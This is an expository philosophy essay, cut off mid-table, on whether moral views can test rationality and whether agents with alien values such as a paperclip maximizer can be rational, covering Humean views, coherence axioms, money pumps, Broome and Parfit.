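# Can moral intuitions test rationality, and can agents with alien values be rational?

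## The question and where it arose

In everyday use, rationality means believing what the evidence supports and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to the goals themselves. On one view, a person or a machine could reason perfectly and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. On the opposing view, some goals are mistaken, and a mind that pursued them would be reasoning badly, however clever it was otherwise. The disagreement matters to anyone who judges a stranger's good sense by their moral opinions, and to researchers who want to know whether a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would come to care about what humans care about.

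The question came up in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, had written a post called *Undiscriminating Skepticism* about how much credit people deserve for rejecting silly beliefs. One commenter proposed a moral question as a test of rationality, and others disputed whether any moral question could test it.

### Skepticism as evidence

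Yudkowsky began by listing things he did not believe in, among them UFOs, astrology, homeopathy and creationism, and argued that a reader could conclude very little from the list about his general rationality. Someone skilled at weighing evidence would reject all of these beliefs, but so would someone who had merely noticed that educated people laugh at them. He thought a question about God had once separated the two, because open scorn for religion met with disapproval even in educated circles. By 2010 there were wide circles in which it did not, so the question no longer separated them.

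Yudkowsky preferred to look at cases where people break with their own circle. He credited the biologist Richard Dawkins for not mocking the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He also credited the psychologist Robyn Dawes for publicizing the lack of experimental support for nearly all schools of psychotherapy when educated people still believed in them. He declined to name a single question to replace the one about God, and instead advised readers to ask any self-described skeptic to defend a belief that most of the skeptic's circle rejects, or to attack one that most of it holds.

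The post also states the requirement as an inequality between two probabilities. For beliefs that a person's circle does not hold:

P(mockery | the belief is false) > P(mockery | the belief is true)

The vertical bar means "given that". If someone would mock an unpopular belief whether or not it was true, the mockery is not evidence about the belief. Yudkowsky's example was Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's investigation of UFO reports, which as he recalled had once explained away an experimental aircraft as the planet Venus. He did not believe in UFOs either, but investigators who would have written "Venus" regardless had provided no evidence against UFOs.

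Dividing the left side of the inequality by the right gives a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 90 percent of people with a disease test positive, and that 9 percent of people without it do too. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/9, or 10. A doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the odds are 1 to 99 before the test and 10 to 99 after a positive result, which is a probability of about 9 percent. The chance of disease has risen roughly ninefold, but the patient is still probably healthy. If 90 percent of healthy people also tested positive, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged.

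The same arithmetic applies to judging the skeptic instead of the belief. If careful and careless people in a group both mock astrology, mocking it is little evidence of careful reasoning, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. One commenter added that a tester would have to keep any good question secret, since people would memorize the approved answer once the question became well known.

### The infanticide proposal

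Under the post, a commenter called DonGeddis offered a question anyway: "Proposed litmus test: infanticide." A *litmus test* of rationality is a single question whose answer supposedly shows whether someone is rational. People use such tests in everyday life, for example when they reject a date for mentioning horoscopes.

DonGeddis held that much of rationality is separating emotion from logic, and that anyone who has given up belief in the soul and accepts abortion has little reason to draw a sharp line at birth. On this view, infants have some value, but it is closer to that of pets than of adult citizens, and parents could euthanize their own infants without criminal penalty. The test was whether a friend who claims to be a rationalist could argue passionately for that conclusion.

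The first reply objected that the test assumed abortion was permissible. DonGeddis agreed that it would not work on people who rejected that premise, and restated the idea as a claim about how many people hold each belief. A significant minority of the world's people are atheists and materialists who think abortion is not wrong, but almost none of them also think infanticide is not wrong. Since the logical step between the positions is small, DonGeddis argued, most of the group must have non-rational reasons either for avoiding the conclusion about infanticide or for holding the earlier beliefs.

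Some commenters liked a milder version. One thought it was enough to address the arguments for and against legal infanticide cogently, without advocating it, and would give some credit just for distinguishing morality from law. Another called willingness to debate the worth of babies and fetuses a strong indicator of rationality. Others have taken the opposite view of that willingness. The legal philosopher Robert George, in *Response to: Is the pro-choice position for infanticide 'madness'?* (2013), calls promoting the permissibility of killing infants "moral madness".

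Yudkowsky rejected the proposal because "things that could arguably depend on values don't make good litmus tests". He illustrated this with an argument someone had once used to try to convert him to vegetarianism: if he was willing to eat pork, he ought to accept eating month-old infants too, since pigs are much smarter. He jokingly answered that this was a convincing case for making it legal to eat month-old infants. His point was that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Two people can accept that if eating pigs is acceptable, so is eating infants, and still reach opposite conclusions. One accepts eating pigs and so accepts eating infants, while the other rejects eating infants and so rejects eating pigs.

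He had himself used a question about killing babies, for a different purpose, in an earlier post, *The Moral Void*. It was a "horrible" interview question for people who wanted to work on Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. It asked whether the candidate would kill babies if that were inherently the right thing to do, and it had no passing answer. Candidates who ticked "no" had to say when else they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who ticked "yes" had to say how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

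### Values and paperclips

Yudkowsky's objection depends on what it means for values to affect an answer. A *terminal value* is something an agent cares about for its own sake; writers on AI also call it a "final goal". An *instrumental value* is something an agent cares about only because it serves another value. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who wants the car keys to open the car, and the car to reach a supermarket that sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the shopper no longer has a reason to want the keys, because they had only instrumental value. If the shopper wants the enjoyment of chocolate for its own sake, that enjoyment is a terminal value, and the shopper still wants it after hearing the news.

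Later in the discussion, commenters argued about whether humans matter more than other animals. One asked whether it is rational to rank humans so far above cows, given relatively simple starting assumptions. Another replied, "Since when were terminal moral values determined by rationality?" The commenter who answered said that "starting assumptions" and terminal moral values are much the same, and that a value which mentions humans in particular is arguably more complex than one about life or minds in general. The commenter added that LessWrong readers tended to distrust complex terminal values because these are more likely to hide inconsistencies and are easier to use as excuses for irrational behavior. The commenter did not call any value itself irrational.

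The thread received replies for at least two years. In one undated comment, a reader asked about the proposed test, "Are you allowed to use moral questions as litmus tests for rationality?" and added that "paper clippers" are rational too. A *paperclip maximizer* is an imagined agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It would care about anything else only so far as it led to more paperclips. Somebody had already posted in this character, declaring infanticide and abortion fine as long as they increase paperclip production. So the maximizer passes DonGeddis's test easily, and its reasoning about infants has nothing to do with souls or fetuses.

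The example depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally skilled with locks but use that skill for opposite purposes, and the thesis generalizes this idea to all kinds of minds.

The same commenter then turned to people who do object to infanticide. Someone might look for an abstract principle that explains why one should not harm babies, find none that survives criticism, and still feel a strong aversion to anyone harming babies anywhere. The commenter suggested that perhaps this person simply values not harming babies, for reasons that go beyond whether a baby counts as a person. The commenter offered a principle, on which a being's present and future degrees of personhood add together, and welcomed objections to it. A successful objection would show that the principle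 described the preference badly, but it would probably lead only to a search for another explanation, without changing the preference itself.

Another participant worried that if people could not hold arbitrary values, such as caring about protecting babies but not fetuses, they might end up with no values at all. A clever logician might argue a person step by step into caring about nothing, without the person being able to identify a wrong step. Someone replied that the problem was the accumulation of small approximations. Each step treats two similar cases as the same, but A may resemble B, and B resemble C, while A and C have little in common. The person can therefore accept each comparison as roughly right and still doubt the conclusion. The worried participant was not fully satisfied, and suggested that the honest answer to a demand for justification might be a shrug, because human preferences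 came from evolution and need not fit together.

### Three questions

The exchange mixes three questions that should be treated separately. One is whether rationality limits terminal values. Nobody in the discussion doubted that it limits beliefs and choices. *Epistemic rationality* is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, which the shopper fails to do if he dismisses the radio report because it is unwelcome. *Instrumental rationality* is choosing well given one's own beliefs and terminal values. A shopper who believes the report, wants only chocolate, and drives to the empty store anyway is instrumentally irrational.

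Many philosophers add *coherence*, the requirement that preferences fit together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea could pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Coherence restricts how a person's preferences relate to each other, but not what they are about. *Substantive rationality* is a stronger standard, on which some terminal values are irrational. A man who wants to hit his thumb with a hammer, for no further purpose and fully understanding how it will feel, may have coherent preferences, but a defender of substantive rationality can still say that his desire is irrational.

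A separate question is whether aversion is evidence of what a person values. A *moral intuition* is a moral judgment that seems true without being inferred from other judgments, as when a passer-by sees a man kicking a dog for fun and immediately thinks it is wrong. A *moral aversion* is a strong felt resistance to an act, whether or not the person can give a reason for it, as when a father cannot bring himself to tear up a spare photograph of his child. The comment about babies infers a terminal value from an aversion that has outlasted every reason for it. The photograph suggests why someone might hesitate over that inference, since the father may well judge that tearing it up would wrong nobody.

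Whether a moral verdict can test rationality, the question DonGeddis raised, depends on the answers to the other two questions. If rationality sets no limit on terminal values, or none beyond coherence, a moral verdict alone can't show that someone reasoned badly, because a faultless reasoner with unusual values might reach the same verdict. The tester has to find out what the person values and check whether the verdict follows. If a persistent aversion is good evidence of a terminal value, someone who loses every argument and still won't defend infanticide may be reporting a value accurately. If such aversions mostly come from habit or fear of disapproval, the refusal looks more like the failure DonGeddis had in mind.

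If some terminal values are irrational, a verdict could count directly against a person's rationality. The tester would first have to say which values are irrational, and DonGeddis and George would grade the same answer in opposite ways. Proving that an aversion expresses a terminal value would no longer clear the person of irrationality, because the value itself might be irrational.

The answer to the first question also bears on the second. Anyone who trusts a moral question as a test needs to explain why the answers indicate how well someone reasons. Certain values may be irrational. The people who take the test may share so many values that only their reasoning can explain why they disagree. Or certain verdicts and good reasoning may tend to occur together among the people a tester is likely to meet. This last explanation is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which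 agents could exist, not how common each kind is.

In a made-up example of such a test, 10 percent of careful reasoners and 2 percent of careless ones are willing to defend infanticide. A defense then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of careful reasoning, although 90 percent of careful reasoners would not give one. A refusal has a ratio of 90/98, or about 0.92, so the tester learns almost nothing from it.

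## The view that any coherent set of values can be rational

The LessWrong commenter who asked since when rationality had determined terminal moral values expected the answer "never", which the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave in the eighteenth century. Philosophers who agree with Hume on this are called *Humeans*. They hold that no terminal value is irrational in itself, and many add that a person's preferences must at least be coherent. *What's Special about Humeanism* calls the view "the theory to beat" because some form of it seems to underlie the accounts of rationality in the social sciences, decision theory and game theory. Most opponents agree that people usually have reason to do what serves their desires, but think there are also other reasons, or limits on which desires count. Humeans ask what could justify these additions.

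### Hume on reason and passion

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740), Hume attacked the idea that people are virtuous to the extent that they obey reason and resist passion. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion. He argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion.

Hume thought that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or works out what causes what. A merchant who adds up an account is doing mathematics, but only because he wants to know how much will pay his debt. Causal reasoning also needs a desire to motivate action, because learning that a cause and an effect are connected will not move someone who is indifferent to both.

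Hume therefore argued that reason cannot hold a passion back. Only an impulse in the opposite direction could do that, and an impulse strong enough to stop an action could also have started one. On his view, when people say that reason overcame their anger, another passion must have overcome it. This is the context of his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion, unlike a belief, can't be true or false because it doesn't represent anything. Being angry, he said, is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He allowed people to call a passion unreasonable when someone fears or hopes for a thing that doesn't exist, or chooses means that won't achieve the end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. But in both cases, Hume said, strictly speaking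 the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

Hume held that a preference is contrary to reason only if it involves a false judgment. He concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Neither is someone who chooses their own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, though the two preferences are morally far apart.

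He also argued that people think otherwise because they mistake calm passions, which produce little feeling, for conclusions of reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life and "kindness to children". If he was right, someone who calls a defense of infanticide irrational may be mistaking an instinctive kindness to children for a result of reasoning. Defending infanticide calmly doesn't show superior reasoning either, because a calm person may still be moved by passion.

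The weakest step in Hume's argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Fear of a dog, for example, seems to represent the dog as dangerous. Hume can reply that the fear is accompanied by a belief that the dog is dangerous, and that only this belief can be false. An opponent then has to identify something else in the fear, or in an aversion to harming babies, that could be mistaken even when every factual belief is correct.

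### Reasons that start from existing motives

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams developed Hume's idea into a theory of what it means to have a reason. A person has an *internal* reason to do something only if doing it would serve at least one of their existing motives. An *external* reason would apply to people whatever their motives. Williams doubted that there are any external reasons.

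Williams's theory is less crude than the claim that people have reason to do whatever they want. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams said that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. If he drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

Williams also counted loyalties, personal projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things among a person's motives, along with desires, and none of these has to be selfish. Deliberation can change them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may work out what would make it entertaining, and someone who vividly imagines getting what he wanted may stop wanting it. So a Humean can criticize a person's values quite deeply, as long as the criticism starts from something the person already cares about.

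Williams tested the theory on Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motives would never lead him to enlist. The family can still say there is a reason for him to enlist, but Williams asked what this could mean.

A reason for acting must be something that could explain an action, and the supposed external reason can't explain anything Owen does, because it is meant to hold even if he is not motivated. If he came to believe in it, the belief might explain his enlisting, but by then he would care about family honor and so have an internal reason. The defender of external reasons therefore has to explain how he could come to believe it. A moving speech might win him over, but the defender needs him to acquire the motive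 by reasoning correctly. If he reasons from motives he already has, the reason was internal all along, and if he does not, Williams could see nothing for the reasoning to start from.

This last step shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter. Opponents can claim that people sometimes come to see that a consideration matters without deriving this from anything they cared about before. Williams admitted that no sharp line separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion". He thought this vagueness didn't harm his own theory but was a problem for his opponents, who want to accuse people of irrationality and so need to say exactly where the mistake lies.

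Williams accepted that people can criticize Owen, or someone with far worse motives, and that it can be sensible to call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. But he rejected the further charge that such a person is irrational, which he called "bluff" when nothing in the person's own motives supports it. He wrote that the trouble with someone who has only selfish motives "is not characteristically irrationality".

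Critics object that such theories give people too few reasons, since someone who cares nothing for a drowning child seems to have no reason to save it. They also object that the theories give too many, since any silly desire seems to supply a reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, answers that the force of both objections depends on assuming, roughly, that a reason is as strong as the desire behind it. A Humean who drops this assumption can say that a silly desire supplies a reason with almost no weight.

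The best-known hard case for this view comes from Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), which discusses Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer. This Caligula knows that his victims feel pain, so he is not mistaken about the facts. Imagining their pain more vividly only pleases him. He chooses effective means, and none of his other values conflicts with his cruelty. A Humean can call him a monster and try to stop him, but has no grounds for calling him irrational. Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, accept this result, while others take it as a sign that the theory is wrong.

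### What coherence requires

Coherence needs a precise definition if it is to be the only limit on preferences. Decision theorists usually start from four axioms, which go back to 1940s work by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms apply to preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1.

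In the table, L, M and N are lotteries. L ≻ M means the agent prefers L to M, L ∼ M means the agent is indifferent between them, and L ≿ M means the agent either prefers L to M or is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. | L ≿ M or M ≿ L |
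| Transitivity | An agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Continuity | If M ranks between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same chance of N does not change which is preferred. | L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |

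Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some *utility function* represents them. This function assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

A paperclip maximizer easily passes the test of coherence. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips and it must choose one of three machines. Machine A makes 100 paperclips for certain. Machine B has a 50 percent chance of making 300 and otherwise makes none, so its expected utility is 150. Machine C has a 10 percent chance of making 900 and otherwise makes 50, so its expected utility is 90 + 45 = 135. The maximizer prefers B to C and C to A.

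Any two of these numbers can be compared, and "greater than" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. Continuity requires some gamble between B and A to be worth exactly as much as C. A 70 percent chance of B and a 30 percent chance of A is worth 105 + 30 = 135, the same as C. Independence requires B to remain better than A when both are mixed with the same third lottery. If each is mixed with a 50 percent chance of 1,000 paperclips, the mixtures are worth 575 and 550, so the one containing B is still better. The same arithmetic works for any other lotteries over paperclips.

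Now suppose machine B poisons a town's water supply and the other machines do not. The maximizer still chooses B and still satisfies every axiom.

The axioms could not rule this out, because none of them mentions a particular outcome. If a kind person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then so do the reverse preferences, which rank whatever the kind person liked best last, because negating every utility gives a utility function that represents them. The reversed preferences are therefore also coherent.

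### Money pumps

A kind person can fail the same test. A woman who wants to spend a free Saturday helping others might prefer the food bank to the hospital, the hospital to the animal shelter, and the animal shelter to the food bank, each by enough to pay $1 to switch. Suppose she has signed up for the food bank, and an organizer offers her the shelter, then the hospital, then the food bank again, for $1 each time. Like the drinker who keeps swapping tea, coffee and juice, she accepts every offer and ends up where she started, $3 poorer. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the number for the food bank would have to be higher than itself.

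Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. The woman would rather have the food bank and her $3 than the food bank alone, so she does badly by her own standards. The argument therefore works without assuming that she ought to care about money or anything else in particular. This makes it attractive to Humeans, who have no other standards by which to judge her.

The simple version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the woman knows there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her at the food bank with $3 less. Refusing the second would leave her at the shelter with $1 less, which she prefers. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and has lost nothing by her own standards.

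Other series of offers make her lose money even when she looks ahead. Suppose she has not signed up for anything yet. The organizer first offers her the food bank for a $1 fee. If she refuses, she can have the hospital for free. If she refuses that too, she may choose freely between the food bank and the shelter. She reasons backward from that last choice, where she would choose the shelter. Refusing the hospital would therefore lead to the shelter, which she likes less, so she would accept the hospital. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to the hospital, and she prefers the food bank even with the fee. She pays the $1, although she could have had the food bank for free by refusing twice.

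In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends each of the axioms with arguments of this kind. One reply is that the woman could decide at the start to refuse twice and take the food bank, and then stick to the plan. That would save her $1, but at the end she would have to act against her preference for the shelter. So it is open to dispute whether her preferences or her lack of resolve caused the loss.

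Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. A man might have no preference between a nursing job and a teaching job that pays $50,000. He isn't indifferent either, because raising the teacher's salary to $51,000 would not make him prefer teaching. He might therefore swap the $51,000 teaching job for the nursing job, then swap the nursing job for the $50,000 teaching job, and lose $1,000. But he can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley uses rules like this one to argue that an agent can violate the axioms without being liable to choose a course that is worse by its own standards. If Thornley is right, a Humean who relies on money pumps can require less than the four axioms, and even more sets of values will count as rational.

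None of these arguments applies to the paperclip maximizer or Caligula, because each depends on a conflict among an agent's preferences, and theirs don't conflict.

### Broome's objection

The woman at the food bank could reply to the money-pump argument that the food bank after a morning of switching is a different outcome from the food bank she started with. This reply is hard to dismiss. If she enjoys changing her mind, she got something for her $3, and her preferences may not be circular.

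John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, built an objection to Humeanism on replies of this kind. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes two sorts of Humean. An *extreme* Humean says that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational. A *moderate* Humean agrees about single preferences but says that some combinations are irrational. Examples are circular preferences, and preferring the result of one action but preferring to do another, while having no preference between the actions for their own sake. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

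Sometimes it is obviously fair to describe outcomes more finely. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple when offered a big one and a small one. These choices are circular if the outcomes include only the desserts. But the guest also cares that it is rude to take the big apple and leave the host a small one, and the choices are no longer circular once the outcomes include rudeness.

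Broome's own example is a traveler called Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers to stay home. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome. Given a choice between mountaineering and staying home, he prefers mountaineering. He explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. Staying home is therefore two outcomes for him, and his ranking is:

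home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, but anyone can make any preferences transitive by redescribing the options in the same way. Three options make three pairs, and if ties are left out there are two possible preferences in each pair, which gives eight possible patterns. Transitivity rules out two of them, the ones that run in a circle. If we describe every option partly by what it was offered against, "Rome instead of home" and "Rome instead of mountaineering" become different outcomes, and each of the other options also splits into two. No outcome then appears in more than one pair, so the three choices can't form a circle, and transitivity rules out none of the eight patterns.

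Coherence requirements regain their force only if we limit which differences between outcomes count. Hadrien Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) describes the two limits that Broome considered. The first treats outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes whose difference does not justify a preference. Both imply that some preferences are irrational however well they fit with the agent's other preferences, which a Humean denies. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

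### Replies to Broome

James Dreier replied in 1996 that a Humean can limit which differences between outcomes count by asking what Maurice actually cares about. If Maurice cares how staying home compares with the alternative he turned down, his preferences are rational. If he had not noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care about any difference between the two ways of staying home, they are irrational. Dreier proposed testing this by asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying home when the alternative was Rome, although he could never be offered a choice between those two outcomes. If his explanation is sincere, he should prefer staying home.

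This reply answers Broome's challenge by basing the limit on facts about Maurice's mind, without anyone having to judge whether fear of looking like a coward is a good or bad thing to care about.

Mamou objects to Dreier's test itself. He imagines a woman called Mauricette who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome. But going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay home, with Rome as the alternative, than go to the mountains, so the test would wrongly fail her. Mamou adds that someone could also pass the test because of a preference that has nothing to do with what made their preferences circular.

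The examples show that Dreier's question concerns the wrong pair of outcomes for some people. He could ask about every pair, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much, because people would have to compare a great many impossible situations to count as rational. That seems a stronger objection to the test than to the idea behind it. What makes someone's preferences coherent can depend on what the person cares about, even if no short list of questions would reveal it.

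Mamou's own reply is that Broome blames Humeans for something outside their theory. Decision theory starts from a description of the choice and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are circular and irrational if he cares only about the destination, but not if he also cares about looking like a coward. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, but decision theory isn't meant to determine which one is.

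He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die. The two versions offer the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities. To call the answers inconsistent, one has to assume that the participants care only about those numbers, not about any difference between "being saved" and "not dying".

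A different formal theory does not remove the problem. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of "staying home" is an average over the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that staying home is worth 10 to Maurice if he doesn't look like a coward and 0 if he does, that he thinks the two equally likely, and that Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering 4. An option described only as "staying home" is then worth 5, so he should prefer Rome to home and home to mountaineering. He chooses the opposite in both cases, because he knows which alternative he is turning down and values staying home accordingly. As Mamou points out, someone still has to decide which description captures Maurice's choice.

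Mamou concedes that his reply leaves room for an argument against Humeanism at the stage where people describe their choices, since someone could still say that a reasonable person would not care about certain differences. He and Dreier together show that the moderate Humean need not become extreme. Unlike a moderate Humean, an extreme one would excuse Maurice even if he cared only about the destination. But the moderate Humean has to accept much of Broome's conclusion, namely that no pattern of choices is irrational in itself, because somebody with unusual enough concerns could make those choices coherently.

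The same difficulty affects the argument about infanticide on LessWrong. DonGeddis thought that people who accept abortion but reject infanticide are probably inconsistent, since the two are only a small step apart. But they are inconsistent only if they don't care about birth or anything that changes with it. If they do care about any of this for its own sake, a Humean has no basis for calling the distinction irrational. A critic who replies that birth is not a sensible thing to care about is making the kind of judgment that Broome says Humeans cannot make.

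### Why an agent should be coherent

Suppose the woman at the food bank does not claim to enjoy switching. She admits that her preferences are circular and that she is losing money, but says she doesn't mind. A Humean who wants to call her irrational has to explain what is wrong with being incoherent if she doesn't mind it.

The easiest explanation is that incoherent preferences tend to defeat each other, so someone who wants anything has a use for coherence. But this makes coherence an instrumental value, so it gives the woman little reason to change if nobody is likely to offer her such trades, or if changing her preferences would be worse for her than making the trades.

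Niko Kolodny has suggested that people who are disposed to do what they have reason to do need no separate disposition to be coherent. Broome replied in a 2006 comment that they do need one, because acting on reasons often requires correct inferences, and nobody can reliably make those without a disposition to be coherent. Broome's argument explains why a successful paperclip maximizer would have to be largely coherent, since it could not otherwise work out how to make paperclips. It doesn't show that someone who reasons well about nearly everything makes a mistake by tolerating one harmless circle in their preferences.

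A Humean could say instead that coherence is required of everyone, whatever they care about. But then at least one standard does not come from an agent's own motives, and opponents will ask why there should be only one. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) makes a related criticism of Street's theory, arguing that it needs substantive assumptions about what people have reason to do.

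The remaining option is to call someone irrational without implying anything about what they ought to do. In *Practical reason* (2020), Broome separates rationality, which depends only on how well a person's mind is ordered, from what the person ought to do, which can also depend on the world outside it. The man with the glass of petrol may be fully rational, though he ought not to drink it. On this account, a Humean can call the woman irrational without showing that she ought to change, and can call Caligula rational without implying that he may do as he likes.

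The description is then accurate but has less force than people usually think. Williams thought that calling Owen Wingrave irrational was a bluff because nothing Owen cared about supported the charge. If the woman cares about neither her losses nor her coherence, the moderate Humean's charge against her is open to the same complaint.

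## The view that some values are irrational in themselves

Many opponents of Humeanism think that an agent can have irrational values even when none of its preferences conflict. They hold that some things are not worth wanting for their own sake, and some differences are not worth caring about, whatever the agent already cares about. The examples that most later writers discuss come from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

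Parfit agreed with Hume that a desire can't be false. But people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so he thought a desire could be irrational if it gave the person who has it no reason to act. In his view, the reason for pursuing something is usually whatever makes it worth wanting, rather than the desire itself. People help a stranger because the stranger needs help, and they read a novel because it is witty. If nothing makes a thing worth wanting, it is irrational to want it, and it is even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. As an example, Parfit imagined a person who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, although he knows that he will hate it and that it will not ease his guilt or benefit him in any other way.

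Few ordinary desires fail this test. Parfit thought that liking or disliking a physical sensation, such as a cold shower or the squeak of chalk, can't be irrational. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and called this an excellent whim. He even defended couples who leap off a cliff at the height of their ecstasy so that it will never fade, because he could see what they found worth wanting.

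A Humean can reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would want pain for no purpose. Parfit answered by adding a machine that can destroy the world to Hume's own example. Suppose that someone who thinks perfectly clearly would still rather use the machine than have a finger scratched. The Humean must then accept that using it would be rational. If the Humean insists that such a person is by definition not thinking clearly, the definition already contains a judgment about which desires are irrational. If the Humean only predicts that clear thinkers will not have such desires, the prediction may be false, and even if it is true, it does not settle whether the desire would be irrational in someone who had it.

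### Arbitrary lines

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit called this *Future-Tuesday-Indifference*. He thought it irrational because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to mild pain.

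Since nobody is like this, Parfit compared the man with people who are closer to normal. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit imagined another man with a cruder form of this bias, who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit thought it perhaps defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, but he could not see why a pain 53 weeks away should matter half as much as one 52 weeks away. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he criticized the ordinary bias too, because postponing an ordeal doesn't make it any less painful when it comes.

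Parfit's other example is the *within-a-mile altruist*, who gives generously to the victims of a fire or flood if they live less than a mile from his home, but does not help people a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about the people beyond the line, not because he has adopted a rule to limit his giving. Parfit objected that the man cares greatly about some strangers and little about others who differ only in where they live. He did not object to caring more about one's own community, and he thought that a person with no concern for others at all, though "deplorable", may not be irrational.

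The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell agrees. In his blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), he wrote that the Tuesday man's preference "makes arbitrary discriminations" and is ad hoc.

The Tuesday man's preferences can nevertheless be coherent. Let h(d) stand for how good or bad day d will feel to him, with pain as a negative number, and let w(d) stand for how much he now cares about that day. The value he places on a plan is a weighted sum over days:

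U = w(1)h(1) + w(2)h(2) + w(3)h(3) + …

The weight is 0 for every future Tuesday and 1 for every other day. If he always maximizes the expected value of the utility function U, his preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The table shows how he compares an operation that causes 100 units of pain on Tuesday with one that causes 10 units on Wednesday.

| When he chooses | Value of Tuesday's operation | Value of Wednesday's operation | He prefers |
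|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 × (−100) = 0 | 1 × (−10) = −10 | Tuesday's |
| Tuesday morning | 1 × (−100) = −100 | 1 × (−10) = −10 | Wednesday's |

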